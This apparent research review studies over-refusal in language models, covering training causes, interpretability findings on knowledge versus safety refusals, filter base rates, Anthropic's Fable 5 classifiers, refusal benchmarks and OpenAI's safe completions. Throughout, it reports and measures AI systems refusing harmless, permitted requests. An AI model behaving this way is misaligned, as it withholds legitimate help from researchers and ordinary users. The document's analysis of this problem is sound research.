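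| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tuned model | 26% | 20% | 62% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | 66% | 59% | 58% |
| Gradient method only | 72% | 70% | 66% |
| Contrastive loss only | 69% | 66% | 64% |
| Both | 77% | 73% | 70% |

Safety scores barely changed in the Llama models and improved in Gemma. For the two Llama models, most of the gain came from ordinary fine-tuning on 500 examples, including 100 harmless requests of the kind models wrongly refuse. The gradient method's success is only indirect evidence for the explanation, because the method leaves the harmful examples' gradients unchanged.

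### Where the explanations agree and compete

All these accounts hold that refusals learned from harmful requests spread to harmless ones that the model treats as similar. They are largely compatible because they describe different parts of the same training step. Stock refusals give the harmful examples nearly identical targets, which would help explain why their gradients are so alike. Training examples that use the triggers harmlessly counteract the spread of refusals.

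In Lu and colleagues' experiment, adding harmless XSTest questions did not improve Llama 3's score on OR-Bench, yet ordinary fine-tuning with 100 harmless examples greatly improved Chen and colleagues' Llama models. Xue and colleagues' emphasis on matched examples also helps explain this apparent conflict, since some of Chen and colleagues' examples came from OR-Bench and were therefore closer to the test.

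There is more disagreement about whether words or content cause the refusals. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took OR-Bench prompts that eight tuned models had refused and replaced one risky word with a harmless synonym. Refusals fell by between 3 and 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing a neutral word changed them by at most 2 points, so single words clearly matter in these prompts. Rewording the triggers that Xue and colleagues extracted made almost no difference to refusals, but GPT-4o had already removed the harmful wording from those triggers, so only their content was left to cause refusals. Both words and content probably contribute.

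Lu and colleagues think that pretraining leaves harmful and harmless requests too similar, and report that internal features do not separate them reliably. Chen and colleagues think instead that the model separates them partway through processing, but that the separation then weakens. A contrastive loss helped at both a middle layer and the final one, so the remedies do not settle which explanation is right.

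### Whether obscurity itself causes refusals

XSTest and OR-Bench are good evidence for claim C but hardly test claim D. They vary how much a harmless question sounds like a harmful one, and most of their questions are about familiar things such as balloons, fish and Minecraft.

A few XSTest questions are strange as well as risky-sounding. GPT-4 fully refused 52% of the privacy questions about fictional characters, such as one asking for James Bond's social security number, but 8% of those about public figures and organisations. The strangeness might explain this difference, but a social security number is also more sensitive than the Queen's date of birth, which one of the public questions asked for. In Yuan and colleagues' newer set, DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 24% of the fictional privacy questions and none of the public ones. But two-thirds of those refusals were partial, a category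 that includes sensible replies such as saying it doesn't know Harry Potter's passport number.

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest search for words that cause refusals. They added each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts and measured how far it shifted a Qwen model's internal state towards refusal. Sexual terms, slurs and terms for violent crimes had the largest effect. When the ten strongest words from a similar scan were added to harmless prompts that the model almost never refused, the refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words. The ranking suggests that rarity is not a powerful trigger, since obscure but innocent words would then be expected near the top. But rarity could have a smaller effect further down the list, and most of the words tested were among the 50,000 most frequent in English. The search also varied the words in a prompt, not the obscurity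 of the facts it asked about.

Evidence from specialised requests supports the same conclusion. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition. Models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of comparable prompts that did not. All the prompts were specialised, so the difference most likely comes from the wording. Cui and colleagues also note that models refuse very few prompts sampled at random from ordinary datasets, although most of those prompts are probably about familiar subjects.

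Translation comes closer to testing D, because it makes a question less familiar to the model while keeping its meaning. *TukaBench* (2026) gave models harmless prompts with risky wording in English and six African languages. The models often refused about half of the prompts, with no clear difference between English and the African languages, but gave more irrelevant answers in the African languages. However, a model may fail to recognise a risky word in a language it handles poorly, which would lower refusals and could mask an increase caused by unfamiliarity.

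Results on medical questions slightly support D. In *HealMed* (2026), which has about 400 questions per language, GPT-4o refused none in English, six in Swahili (1.5%) and eight in Zulu (2.0%). GPT-5.4, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash together refused three questions across all nine languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that models refuse harmful requests less reliably in little-used languages, so unfamiliar input does not always produce a refusal.

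The best reason to take D seriously is that refusals can spread to questions with no risky wording. After safety training with Alpaca, Xue and colleagues' Llama 3 refused almost all school maths problems. Lu and colleagues found that partway through safety training, a small Qwen model gave about a 10% probability to a refusal when asked what happens when a hurricane forms. Although neither subject is obscure, these results suggest that a model may refuse a question because it is unlike the ones it has learned to answer. That would also make refusals of questions about obscure subjects more likely, since instruction datasets contain few of them. The effect depends heavily on the training method. When Xue and colleagues used the same data in reinforcement learning, the model refused no maths problems.

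Obscurity itself may also trigger safety refusals when the question is about a person. A model cannot easily distinguish a little-known historical figure from a private individual, whom it may have learned to protect. That would fit GPT-5.4's unusual silence about real people in Giordano and Razniewski's test, though they did not establish whether those were safety refusals.

### A matched-pair experiment

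No study seems to have varied how obscure a question's subject is while keeping the risky wording fixed. Such a study would need sets of four questions. One set could cover Socrates and the much less famous general Phocion, both of whom Athens executed with hemlock.

| | Familiar subject | Obscure subject |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | What city did Socrates live in? | What city did Phocion live in? |
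| Risky wording | What poison killed Socrates? | What poison killed Phocion? |

Comparing the rows measures the effect of risky wording (claim C), and comparing the columns measures the effect of obscurity. If a model makes safety refusals on 1% of plain questions about familiar subjects and 6% of those about obscure ones, obscurity causes refusals by itself (claim D). If the rate is 1% for both kinds of plain question, but 5% for risky-sounding questions about familiar subjects and 15% for those about obscure ones, obscurity matters only when a question already sounds dangerous. Badhe and colleagues' remark about "obscure but harmless queries" could refer to either pattern.

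The researchers should count only safety refusals, since a model is less likely to know an obscure fact, such as how Phocion died, and may decline to answer for that reason. They would also need several phrasings of each question, because small changes in a prompt can greatly affect how often a model refuses. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), several models refused to judge whether a text was offensive far more often when the prompt did not insist on an answer. Finally, the researchers would have to test the same model trained with and without safety examples, to show that any effect of obscurity comes from safety training.

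The experiment would be cheap but would need many questions, because current models seldom refuse harmless ones. Detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 4% with 80% probability takes about 1,100 questions in each of the four groups. Researchers could use PopQA's templates and page views for the plain questions and write similar templates for the risky ones.

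## Whether the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism

A model asked for the phone number of a little-known local historian may decline because it never learned the number, or because it treats the request as a breach of privacy. "I can't share that information" would fit either reason. Giordano and Razniewski had this problem in interpreting GPT-5.4's silence about real people. A model's wording can also mislead. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* reports that models often announce a refusal and then answer anyway, or do the reverse.

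Several research groups have therefore looked inside models for the difference between knowledge refusals and safety refusals. Their findings bear on claim D because, if the two share a mechanism, safety training could strengthen both. A model might then start declining questions about obscure subjects even when nothing in them sounds dangerous.

### Matched questions

Ordinary tests of knowledge-based refusals use trivia, while those of safety-based refusals use requests for help with crimes, so the two are hard to compare. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four questions with the same topic and nearly the same wording. They gave the model that wrote the questions the following example, in which all four questions ask how to find a phone number.

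| | Model should refuse | Model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Zane Carter, a character in a novel | The Library of Congress |
| Safety | Sarah Johnson, who lives in the user's building | The building's management office |

Son and colleagues kept a set only if all six of their test models refused the two questions in the first column and answered the two in the second. Three were tuned versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The other three were the same models after further training in both kinds of refusal.

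As a model reads a question, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. Son and colleagues recorded these at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply, and calculated two averages for each layer:

d_K = average of [h(knowledge refusal) − h(its answerable match)]

d_S = average of [h(safety refusal) − h(its harmless match)],

where h stands for the activations. The subtraction should cancel the topic and wording that each pair shares and leave the difference between refusing and answering. The cosine of the angle between the two directions,

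cos(d_K, d_S) = (d_K · d_S) / (|d_K| |d_S|),

is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in Llama 3, which has 4,096 numbers per layer, would usually score within about 0.03 of zero.

At the layer where the two directions were closest, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model. It was 0.78 and 0.72 for two newer models, and 0.76 on a separate set of 125 examples based on XSTest.

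Some of this alignment may be unrelated to refusing. In the phone-number example, both questions in the first column name a person and both in the second name an institution. After the subtraction, both directions therefore include the difference between people and institutions, which makes them look more alike. Son and colleagues checked whether the shared sentence templates explained the similarity, and found that the two refused questions resembled each other less than the two answerable ones did. But the same result would appear if the answerable questions were alike because both named institutions. The instructions for writing the answerable questions recommended public institutions for both kinds, so the flaw may affect many of the sets.

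### A lopsided overlap

Son and colleagues next trained simple detectors to tell from the activations whether the model refused a question. A detector trained on safety refusals and their matches was right 82% to 86% of the time on similar questions, and 80% to 86% of the time on knowledge refusals and their matches. A detector trained on knowledge refusals was right about 95% of the time on similar questions but only 58% to 63% of the time on safety refusals, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

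They conclude that safety refusals rely more on the shared mechanism, while knowledge refusals also involve something specific to them. A simpler explanation is that the knowledge questions ask about invented people and things, so a detector can do very well on them by picking up signs of an invented name. Those signs don't help with an ordinary name like Sarah Johnson. The detector's cut-off between refusing and answering may also suit only one kind of question, even if the underlying direction is useful for both.

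The two kinds of refusal differed mainly in the last few layers. Son and colleagues also worked out which words each final-layer direction makes more likely. The shared part made "sorry" and "regret" more likely relative to "yes" and "sure". The part that differed made words such as "presently" more likely for knowledge refusals, and "illegal" and "privacy" more likely for safety refusals. They call this pattern "commit-then-specify", in which the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds.

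That can't be the full explanation, because a model must detect some sign of danger or ignorance before it can commit to refusing. Earlier layers probably detect that sign and the last layers put it into words. The late separation may also look sharper than it is, because activations usually grow from layer to layer and Son and colleagues did not rescale them for this measurement.

### The act of refusing and the reason for it

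*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) reports much less overlap. It also used matched pairs, such as a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the same question about an invented novel. In Qwen3-4B, the cosine between the knowledge and safety directions was 0.19, which is about ten times the typical size for random directions in this model but far below 0.70.

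The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the gap. Itai and colleagues matched the questions within each pair, but their knowledge pairs were trivia questions and their safety pairs were instructions, so the two kinds of pair shared little wording. Unlike Itai and colleagues, Son and colleagues required the model to refuse the questions it should refuse, so their directions contain the act of refusing as well as the reason for it.

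Models can represent a question as impossible and still answer it. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) studied mathematics and code questions that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540°. Across 11 models, a single direction separated these questions from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.94, before the model had written anything. The models still often answered, and almost never used ordinary refusal wording. The cosine between this direction and the safety-refusal direction averaged 0.087, or 0.24 without a step that removes patterns common to answerable questions. In six pairs of base and tuned models, the two directions were nearly as far apart before tuning as after.

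Safety refusals seem to show the same separation. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that a model's judgement that a request is harmful is represented along a different direction from its tendency to refuse. The overlap that Son and colleagues found may therefore come mostly from the act of declining, with separate signals for ignorance and danger leading to it.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* after comparing 11 kinds of refusal. Safety refusals formed one cluster, and refusals due to missing information or abilities formed another. Typical cosines between kinds were 0.4 to 0.6, but this is weak evidence of a shared mechanism because, for most kinds, Joad and colleagues subtracted the average for the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for two kinds of refusal and the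 harmless pool were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the cosine would be 0.5 even if the refusals had nothing special in common.

Their better evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of the same features were active in different kinds of refusal. Others were specific to one kind and affected how the model phrased it. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) likewise found, in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, that the two kinds of refusal are distinct but not independent.

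### Names the model does not recognise

None of these comparisons explains how a model detects that a name is unfamiliar. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They first gave it the start of a sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, without the chat format, and it filled in "pickleball". When they asked in the chat format, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

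Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people suppress it, and the model answers "Basketball". The model therefore declines unless the features for known people are active, and it doesn't need a separate signal that it lacks the answer.

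This can go wrong when a name is familiar but the fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the features for known names were active, which weakened the default tendency to decline. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, it replied that it could not confidently name one. The mechanism would therefore be better at preventing false answers about obscure people than false answers about obscure facts about famous people.

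The account is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are successes. In one of their tests, strengthening the features for unfamiliar names failed to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

Earlier work on other models supports the main idea. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. In all four categories, some features were active almost only for known subjects and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, one feature responded to *12 Angry Men* and another to the nonexistent *20 Angry Men*. The features that best separated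 the two groups were in the middle layers.

Ferrando and colleagues used a tool trained on the base model to find features for known and unknown subjects, and the same features affected refusals in the tuned model. When they strengthened the unknown-subject feature in the smallest Gemma 2 model, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects. The effect was weaker in a larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B. A base model therefore already distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and instruction tuning seems to connect that distinction to refusal.

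Lindsey and colleagues suggest that safety refusals arise in a similar way. In their account, the model learns about many specific dangers during pretraining, and tuning then links these to general features for harmful requests, which lead to a refusal. They did not establish that these features act on the same "can't answer" group. If the features do, or if both routes meet later, claim D has a possible mechanism.

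### How safety training could reach obscure questions

A simplified model shows how this would work. Suppose a model declines whenever

default caution + signs of harm > familiarity.

Suppose default caution is 2, and familiarity is 5 for Socrates and 2.5 for Phocion, the obscure general from the proposed experiment. The model answers plain questions about both men because familiarity exceeds caution in each case. If safety training raises default caution to 3, the model still answers questions about Socrates but declines those about Phocion, even though neither set of questions sounds dangerous.

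If default caution stays at 2 but the word "poison" adds 1 to the signs of harm, the model again declines only the question about Phocion. A refusal trigger too weak to stop an answer about a famous subject could still stop one about an obscure subject.

A refusal's wording may not show its cause. If the last layers supply the stated reason, a model that declines because safety training made it more cautious may still say that it does not know about Phocion. Researchers who sort refusals by stated reason would count this as a knowledge refusal and miss the effect of safety training.

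### Training one kind of refusal and measuring the other

The most direct evidence of spillover comes from training runs by Son and colleagues. They trained knowledge refusals with CRaFT, which teaches a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong, and safety refusals with FalseReject, a dataset meant to teach models to refuse unsafe requests without refusing harmless ones. They tried each alone and one after the other, in both orders.

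| Further training | TriviaQA refused: Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 2 | Safe XSTest refused: Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 25% | 12% | 26% | 35% | 83% |
| Knowledge only | 40% | 45% | 37% | 60% | 55% | 69% |
| Safety only | 32% | 40% | 42% | 12% | 20% | 80% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 30% | 44% | 24% | 15% | 18% | 32% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 50% | 44% | 45% | 75% | 66% | 84% |

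Safety training alone made all three models refuse many more trivia questions but fewer of the harmless XSTest questions. A model can therefore improve on the usual test of over-refusal while becoming less willing to answer ordinary factual questions. In Llama 3, the extra refusals almost entirely replaced right answers, which fell from 63% to 49%, while wrong answers stayed at about 19%. Qwen2.5 did better, with right answers falling by 6 percentage points and wrong answers by 10.

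The order of training mattered too. With safety training first, correct answers on TriviaQA fell from 63% to 42% in Llama 3, from 45% to 41% in Qwen2.5 and from 68% to 44% in Gemma 2. With knowledge training first, the final scores were 57%, 45% and 67%. Son and colleagues suggest that training on safety first makes a model generally reluctant to respond, and that knowledge training then adds to this reluctance.

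For the XSTest results, the last training stage may matter more. Knowledge training alone raised refusals of harmless questions from 26% to 60% in Llama 3 and from 35% to 55% in Qwen2.5, and FalseReject could undo this increase only if it came afterwards. The increase also shows that training on knowledge refusals affects safety tests, even though the detectors transferred poorly in that direction. The detectors therefore do not reliably predict the effects of training.

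This spillover does not always occur. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained Qwen3-4B for ten steps on a single word problem about the cost of a phone call, with the initial price left out. The share of unanswerable questions the model handled correctly rose from 47% to 86%. The training update was almost at right angles to one that would teach safety refusals (cosine −0.03), and the model still refused none of the harmless requests in a safety test. CRaFT's effects may spread further because it trains on many identical "I don't know" replies, much as stock refusals spread in Kim and Kim's experiments. But a missing price is also quite different from an unfamiliar name. Li and Gu also did not test whether safety training affects knowledge refusals.

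The TriviaQA results don't establish claim D either. Son and colleagues did not sort the questions by popularity or report the reasons the models gave for refusing. They also did not train a comparison model on ordinary instructions without refusals, so some of the change may come from further fine-tuning of any kind. Gemma 2's accuracy on MMLU fell from 71% to 57% after safety training, which suggests wider damage. Some of the starting figures are also odd. For example, the original Llama 3 refused every unsafe XSTest question but only 21% of the openly harmful requests in another test.

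Results from widely used models suggest that any spillover to plain questions is small. When the prompt did not mention refusing, the models that Zong and colleagues tested rarely declined PopQA questions, many of which concern obscure subjects. But PopQA contains no requests for phone numbers or mentions of poison, so these results would not have shown a combined effect of obscurity and risky wording.

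## The trade-off between refusing and helping

A developer has to decide how many mistaken refusals to accept. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless questions that a system refuses, and the miss rate is the share of harmful questions that it answers. A system can avoid all misses by refusing everything, or all false refusals by answering everything, so neither rate is very useful without the other.

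### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Because harmful questions are rare, a filter that blocks only a small share of harmless questions can still block more of them than harmful ones. If 100 of 100,000 questions are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of these and blocks 1% of the rest will block 95 harmful questions and 999 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
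| Answered | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The filter is wrong about only 1% of harmless questions, yet 91% of its blocks are mistakes. If b is the share of questions that are harmful, t the share of harmful questions the filter catches and f the share of harmless ones it blocks, then

mistaken share of blocks = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + t·b].

Cutting the false blocks by 85% would leave about 150 of them, and they would still make up 61% of all blocks. To bring that share down to half, the filter could block no more than about one in 1,050 harmless questions.

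Test sets contain a much larger share of harmful questions than ordinary use does, so they understate the share of refusals that are mistakes. If a model refused 4% of XSTest's 250 safe questions and all 200 unsafe ones, 10 of its 210 refusals would be mistakes. If only one question in every thousand were harmful and the model refused at the same rates, about 98% of its refusals would be mistakes.

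A filter that is usually wrong when it blocks a question may still be worth having. The filter in the example blocks about 10.5 harmless questions for each harmful one, so it does more good than damage if answering a harmful question is more than 10.5 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The same reasoning applies to the penalty rule for wrong answers, where the right threshold depends on how bad an error is.

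But the average can mislead a developer deciding whether to make the filter stricter. Suppose a stricter setting catches 98 of the harmful questions but blocks 5% of the harmless ones. It stops three more harmful questions and blocks 3,996 more harmless ones, or 1,332 for each additional harmful question stopped. That may be a good trade-off for questions about biological weapons but a very bad one for questions about picking locks.

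### The filters around Claude Fable 5

Anthropic faced this choice in June 2026 when it released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time. It added classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier detects such a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

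The company set the classifiers cautiously and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. On average, they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes harmful requests, so the share of sessions with a mistaken fallback must be lower. But it is also an average over all users, and most people who use a chatbot for spreadsheets or essays never ask about the blocked subjects.

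Anthropic later wrote that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with filters that blocked almost all biology queries. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, while Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index of model ability, mostly on science questions.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced an update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic's staff rewrote the rules that tell the classifier what to block, listing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. The staff then used the rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 itself now answers most questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology. Questions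 about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Claude Opus 5.

If the retrained classifier still catches everything it should, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks involved requests that Anthropic now considers safe for Fable 5 to answer. The company checked that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends. But it gave no miss rate, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better distinguishing safe requests from harmful ones and how much came from simply blocking fewer requests.

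The number of mistakes also depends on how they are defined. In the September system card for Fable 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic defines a false positive as a blocked use that the classifier is not intended to block. The classifier is intended to block a vaccine researcher's legitimate question about growing a virus, so blocking it isn't a false positive under this definition. The filters therefore stop more harmless questions than the number of false positives shows.

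After suspending access to Fable 5, Anthropic restored it with a new cybersecurity classifier that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The filters around Fable 5.1 have a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model is more capable in that area, but they produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's filters did at launch.

### What the model refuses without the filters

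A classifier is separate from the tuned model, and Anthropic can loosen it without changing the model, so none of this is evidence that instruction tuning causes over-refusal. Only refusals that the model itself writes can show how safety training has affected it.

In its system cards, Anthropic describes over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, as rare. In the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, it reports very low rates of over-refusal on requests related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. In July, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 among the recent models that refuse the fewest harmless requests, and reported that the model still gave harmless replies to most harmful requests. In the September card, Anthropic again describes over-refusal as rare for Mythos 5.1.

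Claude Sonnet 5 is an exception. Anthropic found that in Claude Code, a programming tool, it refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. So the usual trade-off still exists in the models themselves, at least in a subject where harmless and harmful requests look alike.

A model with a low refusal rate in its system card can therefore still refuse often on particular subjects. *RefusalBench*, a leaderboard for biology research, tests models on 47 harmless, 47 borderline and 47 dual-use prompts, five times each. It also includes 75 trials with clearly dangerous prompts, to check that models refuse when they should. The refusal rates for dangerous prompts below are calculated from the leaderboard's combined score, which is the share of dangerous prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused.

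| Model | Harmless refused | Dual-use refused | Clearly dangerous refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 17% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 95% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 0% | 9% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Claude Opus 4.8, the model that initially handled Fable 5's blocked biology questions, refused 57% of the harmless prompts, though a partly different panel of AI judges graded it. Researchers whose questions were passed to it may therefore have often been refused anyway. The leaderboard doesn't separate refusals that a model wrote from blocks by a developer's filter, so some of these rates may be weak evidence about tuning.

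### Models that do better on both errors

In the biology results, models with fewer false refusals did not always have more misses, so developers do not all face the same fixed trade-off. Grok 4.20 refused 3% of the harmless prompts and Kimi K2.6 refused 91%, yet both refused essentially all the clearly dangerous ones. Refusals of harmless prompts more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, with no measurable gain on dangerous or dual-use prompts because Opus 4.6 already refused them all.

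The extra caution may have a benefit that the test can't detect. The test's dangerous prompts are openly dangerous, whereas a real attacker would disguise them. The miss rates that matter most are also tiny, which makes them the hardest to measure. Even a model that refused every dangerous prompt in 75 independent trials could have a true miss rate of up to about 4%, which would be far too high for questions about weapons.

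In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) looked for the pattern in 21 open models, using OR-Bench, XSTest and two sets of prompts about social groups. Two other language models sorted the replies into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers, making about 14 million judgements in all. These are some of the results on OR-Bench, which includes both harmful and harmless requests.

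| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

The Qwen2.5 models rarely refused harmless requests or gave unsafe answers, while Airavata, a model from India, often did both. Llama-3.1-8B refused a third as many harmless requests as Llama-3-8B, a model of the same size from the same developer. It gave slightly more unsafe answers, but the difference was within the margin of error.

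Al Hasan and Biswas report a correlation of −0.03 between the two error rates and conclude that they are effectively independent, which overstates the evidence. With 21 models, the true correlation could lie between about −0.46 and 0.41, and the near-zero figure depends heavily on Airavata. For 18 of the other models, the correlation calculated from the published OR-Bench rates is about −0.4. Models that refused more harmless requests tended to give fewer unsafe answers, but the tendency was weak enough that some models did well on both.

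We also can't infer from a correlation across models what happens when a developer makes a single model more cautious. A stricter prompt or threshold usually leads a model to answer fewer harmful questions but refuse more harmless ones, a trade-off similar to the one for knowledge refusals. Both errors become less common only if the model gets better at telling harmful questions from harmless ones. The changes to training data that reduce false refusals do so partly by improving this ability, which is why some of them reduce safety so little.

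The audit is more reliable on false refusals than on unsafe answers. The two judges' false refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but their unsafe answer rates correlated at only 0.36. One judge found that Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.11% of the hateful prompts, while the other found 1.12%. To see which judge was better, one of the researchers read 50 cases in which the judges supposedly disagreed, and sided with one judge in 47 and the other in 41. Those counts can't both be right if the judges gave different labels in all 50 cases, because the researcher could agree with only one judge in each case.

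Refusal rates also depend on the test. Airavata refused 41% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts but under 2% of the safe XSTest questions. On XSTest alone, it would appear less prone to over-refusal than Llama-3-8B, which refused 4% of the safe questions.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines both errors into one score. The index covers 56 models and draws on five tests, including a version of OR-Bench and a new set of requests that use common tricks to get around refusals. Each harmful request has harmless counterparts of the same type. The score is a weighted average of the shares of harmful requests refused and harmless requests answered, with more weight on the refusals.

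Combining the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on harmless ones stops a model from getting the top score by refusing everything, but a single score doesn't show which error a model makes. If the refusal rate counted twice as much as the answer rate, a model that refused 98% of harmful requests and answered 74% of harmless ones would score 90, the same as a model that managed 90% on both. Someone choosing a model for a school library would want to see both rates.

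The index is also a poor guide to how well different developers tuned their models. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the companies' own services, but runs open models without any safety classifiers, because a determined attacker could do the same. The results therefore compare what attackers would face. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, so it leaves out subjects such as privacy, where the right reply depends on context. This makes the scoring less controversial, but it excludes the disputed cases, where false refusals are hardest to avoid.

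### Judging the answer instead of the question

All these measurements classify each reply as either a refusal or an answer. OpenAI's researchers have tried to avoid that choice by training models to give as much help as they safely can. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5.

The main example in OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* is a question about how to ignite a firework. The person asking may be preparing a display or building explosives. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full technical details when the question was worded neutrally, but refused outright when the wording was more suspicious. The information would have been equally dangerous in both cases, so refusing based on wording did not stop anyone who could rephrase the question.

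Safe completion starts with supervised fine-tuning on three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a general answer without operational details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, one reward model scores how safe the reply is (s) and another how helpful it is (h), each from 0 to 1. The total reward is

r = h · s.

Suppose a question is safe to discuss in general but dangerous in detail, and the scores are as follows.

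| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The general explanation earns the highest reward. If the question is harmless, full instructions also have a safety score of 1 and earn 0.9, so the reward discourages needless refusals as well. But this works only if the reward model correctly scores the full answer as safe. If it gives a harmless answer a safety score of 0.1, the model will learn to withhold that answer. Scoring the answer still requires judging whether it is harmful, but the reply provides more evidence for that judgment than the question does.

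The formula also trades some safety for helpfulness. A reply with h = 1 and s = 0.8 scores higher than the general explanation in the table, even though it mildly violates the rules. OpenAI says the aim is to be as helpful as possible within safety limits, but multiplying the two scores sets a strict limit only if every violation gets a safety score close to zero.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, and o3 with GPT-5. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had another model grade the replies. In the controlled comparison, safe completion made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on harmless and malicious prompts about the same. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many ways besides their safety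 training.

People who rated the replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity reached similar conclusions.

| Comparison | Rated safe, refusal training | Rated safe, safe completion | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

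These results are good for dual-use questions, but they are weaker evidence about over-refusal. In the controlled comparison, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4, and only slightly on clearly harmless ones. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety advice 2 and a reply with useful alternatives 3, so politer and fuller refusals would by themselves produce much of the gain on malicious prompts.

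Some harmless users may even get less help. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 declined to give the figures and pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data. A qualified technician would have got more from o3. A test that counts only outright refusals could miss this loss because GPT-5's reply contains useful advice.

### Who bears each cost

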